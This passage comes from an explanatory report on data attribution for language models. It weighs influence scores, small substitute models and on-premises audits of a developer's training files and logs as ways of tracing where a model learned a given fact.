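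With an open-weight model such as Llama, an auditor could calculate an influence score for any text they supply. A high score is not evidence that the model was trained on that text, because the formula gives a score either way, and Zhang and colleagues show that the training makes little difference to it. They used TRAK to predict how GPT-2's loss would change after extra training on different parts of a dataset. The predictions had a rank correlation with the actual losses of 0.16 when the gradients came from a model trained on the dataset, and 0.18 when they came from GPT-2 before that training.

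The remaining option is to trace the fact in an open model with published training data and infer that the closed model learned it in the same way. This assumes that the two models learn alike from the same text and were trained on similar text.

There is some evidence that small models can stand in for larger ones in data attribution. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets. The datasets that gave small models a low loss mostly did the same for models with 760 million parameters, though the agreement was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, the two question-answering tests. For image classifiers, attribution scores from a model 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's losses almost as well as the large model's own scores did, but both rank correlations were low, at 0.19 and 0.21.

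Zhang and colleagues found that a substitute model needs a design similar to the target model's. Scores from DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, predicted GPT-2's losses about as well as GPT-2's own scores did. For an image classifier, several substitutes with a different design did much worse, and training them to imitate the target's outputs hardly helped. This can be a problem for outsiders, who can see a closed model's outputs but may not know its design.

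Other evidence is less favourable. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared influence rankings of the same examples of bad advice across models. Rankings from two training runs of one model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education.

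Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested closed models directly in *Surrogate Fidelity*, but they studied the influence of sentences in a prompt, not of training text. They compared open models with older GPT and Gemini models on yes-or-no questions. In the typical pair, one model's confidence in its answers explained 67% of the variation in the other's, compared with 40% for the effect of deleting a sentence from the prompt. Two models can agree on an answer for different reasons, and they may also have learned it from different training text.

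In all the attribution studies, the substitute and the target had the same training data, so the results provide no evidence for the second assumption. Suppose OLMo learned a fact from a newspaper that another developer excluded, and that developer's model learned it from a licensed biography. Attribution on OLMo would identify the wrong source for the other model, even if both models learned in the same way. A better test would be to trace the same facts in two open models with different published corpora, such as OLMo and Pythia, and compare the kinds of document found. Until someone does this, a trace through a substitute can only suggest which kinds of text to look for.

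### What an auditor could do on the developer's premises

An auditor with the developer's final training files, logs and weights could measure exposure directly. The files would include synthetic text and exclude everything the filters removed, and the logs would show how often training used each document. As with an open corpus, the auditor could search for passages containing both names and read a random sample to estimate how many state the fact. Counting each passage as many times as training used it would give an estimate of exposure, though it would miss statements that omit either name.

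The auditor could also trace individual answers. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace works for any model if the provider has its full training data. The auditor could report the number and type of matching documents without publishing the text.

Influence scores would be possible, but at TrackStar's storage rate, the compressed gradients for 10 trillion tokens would fill about 5.4 petabytes, and calculating them would take roughly as much computation as another pass of training. Searching for likely passages first and scoring only those would take less storage and computation, but it would miss unexpected ones, such as the passage about the other Alemayehu.

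Retraining would give stronger evidence. The developer could train two small models of the same design as the large one, one on a sample of the real data and the other on the same sample without the passages that state the fact. The results from Khaddaj and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues are most relevant to this test, because the small models' data and design would match the large model's.

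With true exposures for a few thousand facts from one such visit, the auditor could fit the curve that relates recall to exposure for that model and measure how far counts from Dolma or a search engine differ from the true figures. If the developer let the auditor publish these results, anyone could use them to estimate the exposure of other facts.

Data attribution depends on complete records, but a developer might have lost some of the logs or might hand over only part of the data. The auditor could check by repeating a few training steps from a saved copy of the model and comparing the resulting weights with the next saved copy. A trace may also end at synthetic text, because OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with earlier models. If GPT-5.6 wrote the passage, finding out where GPT-5.6 learned the fact would require its training data too.
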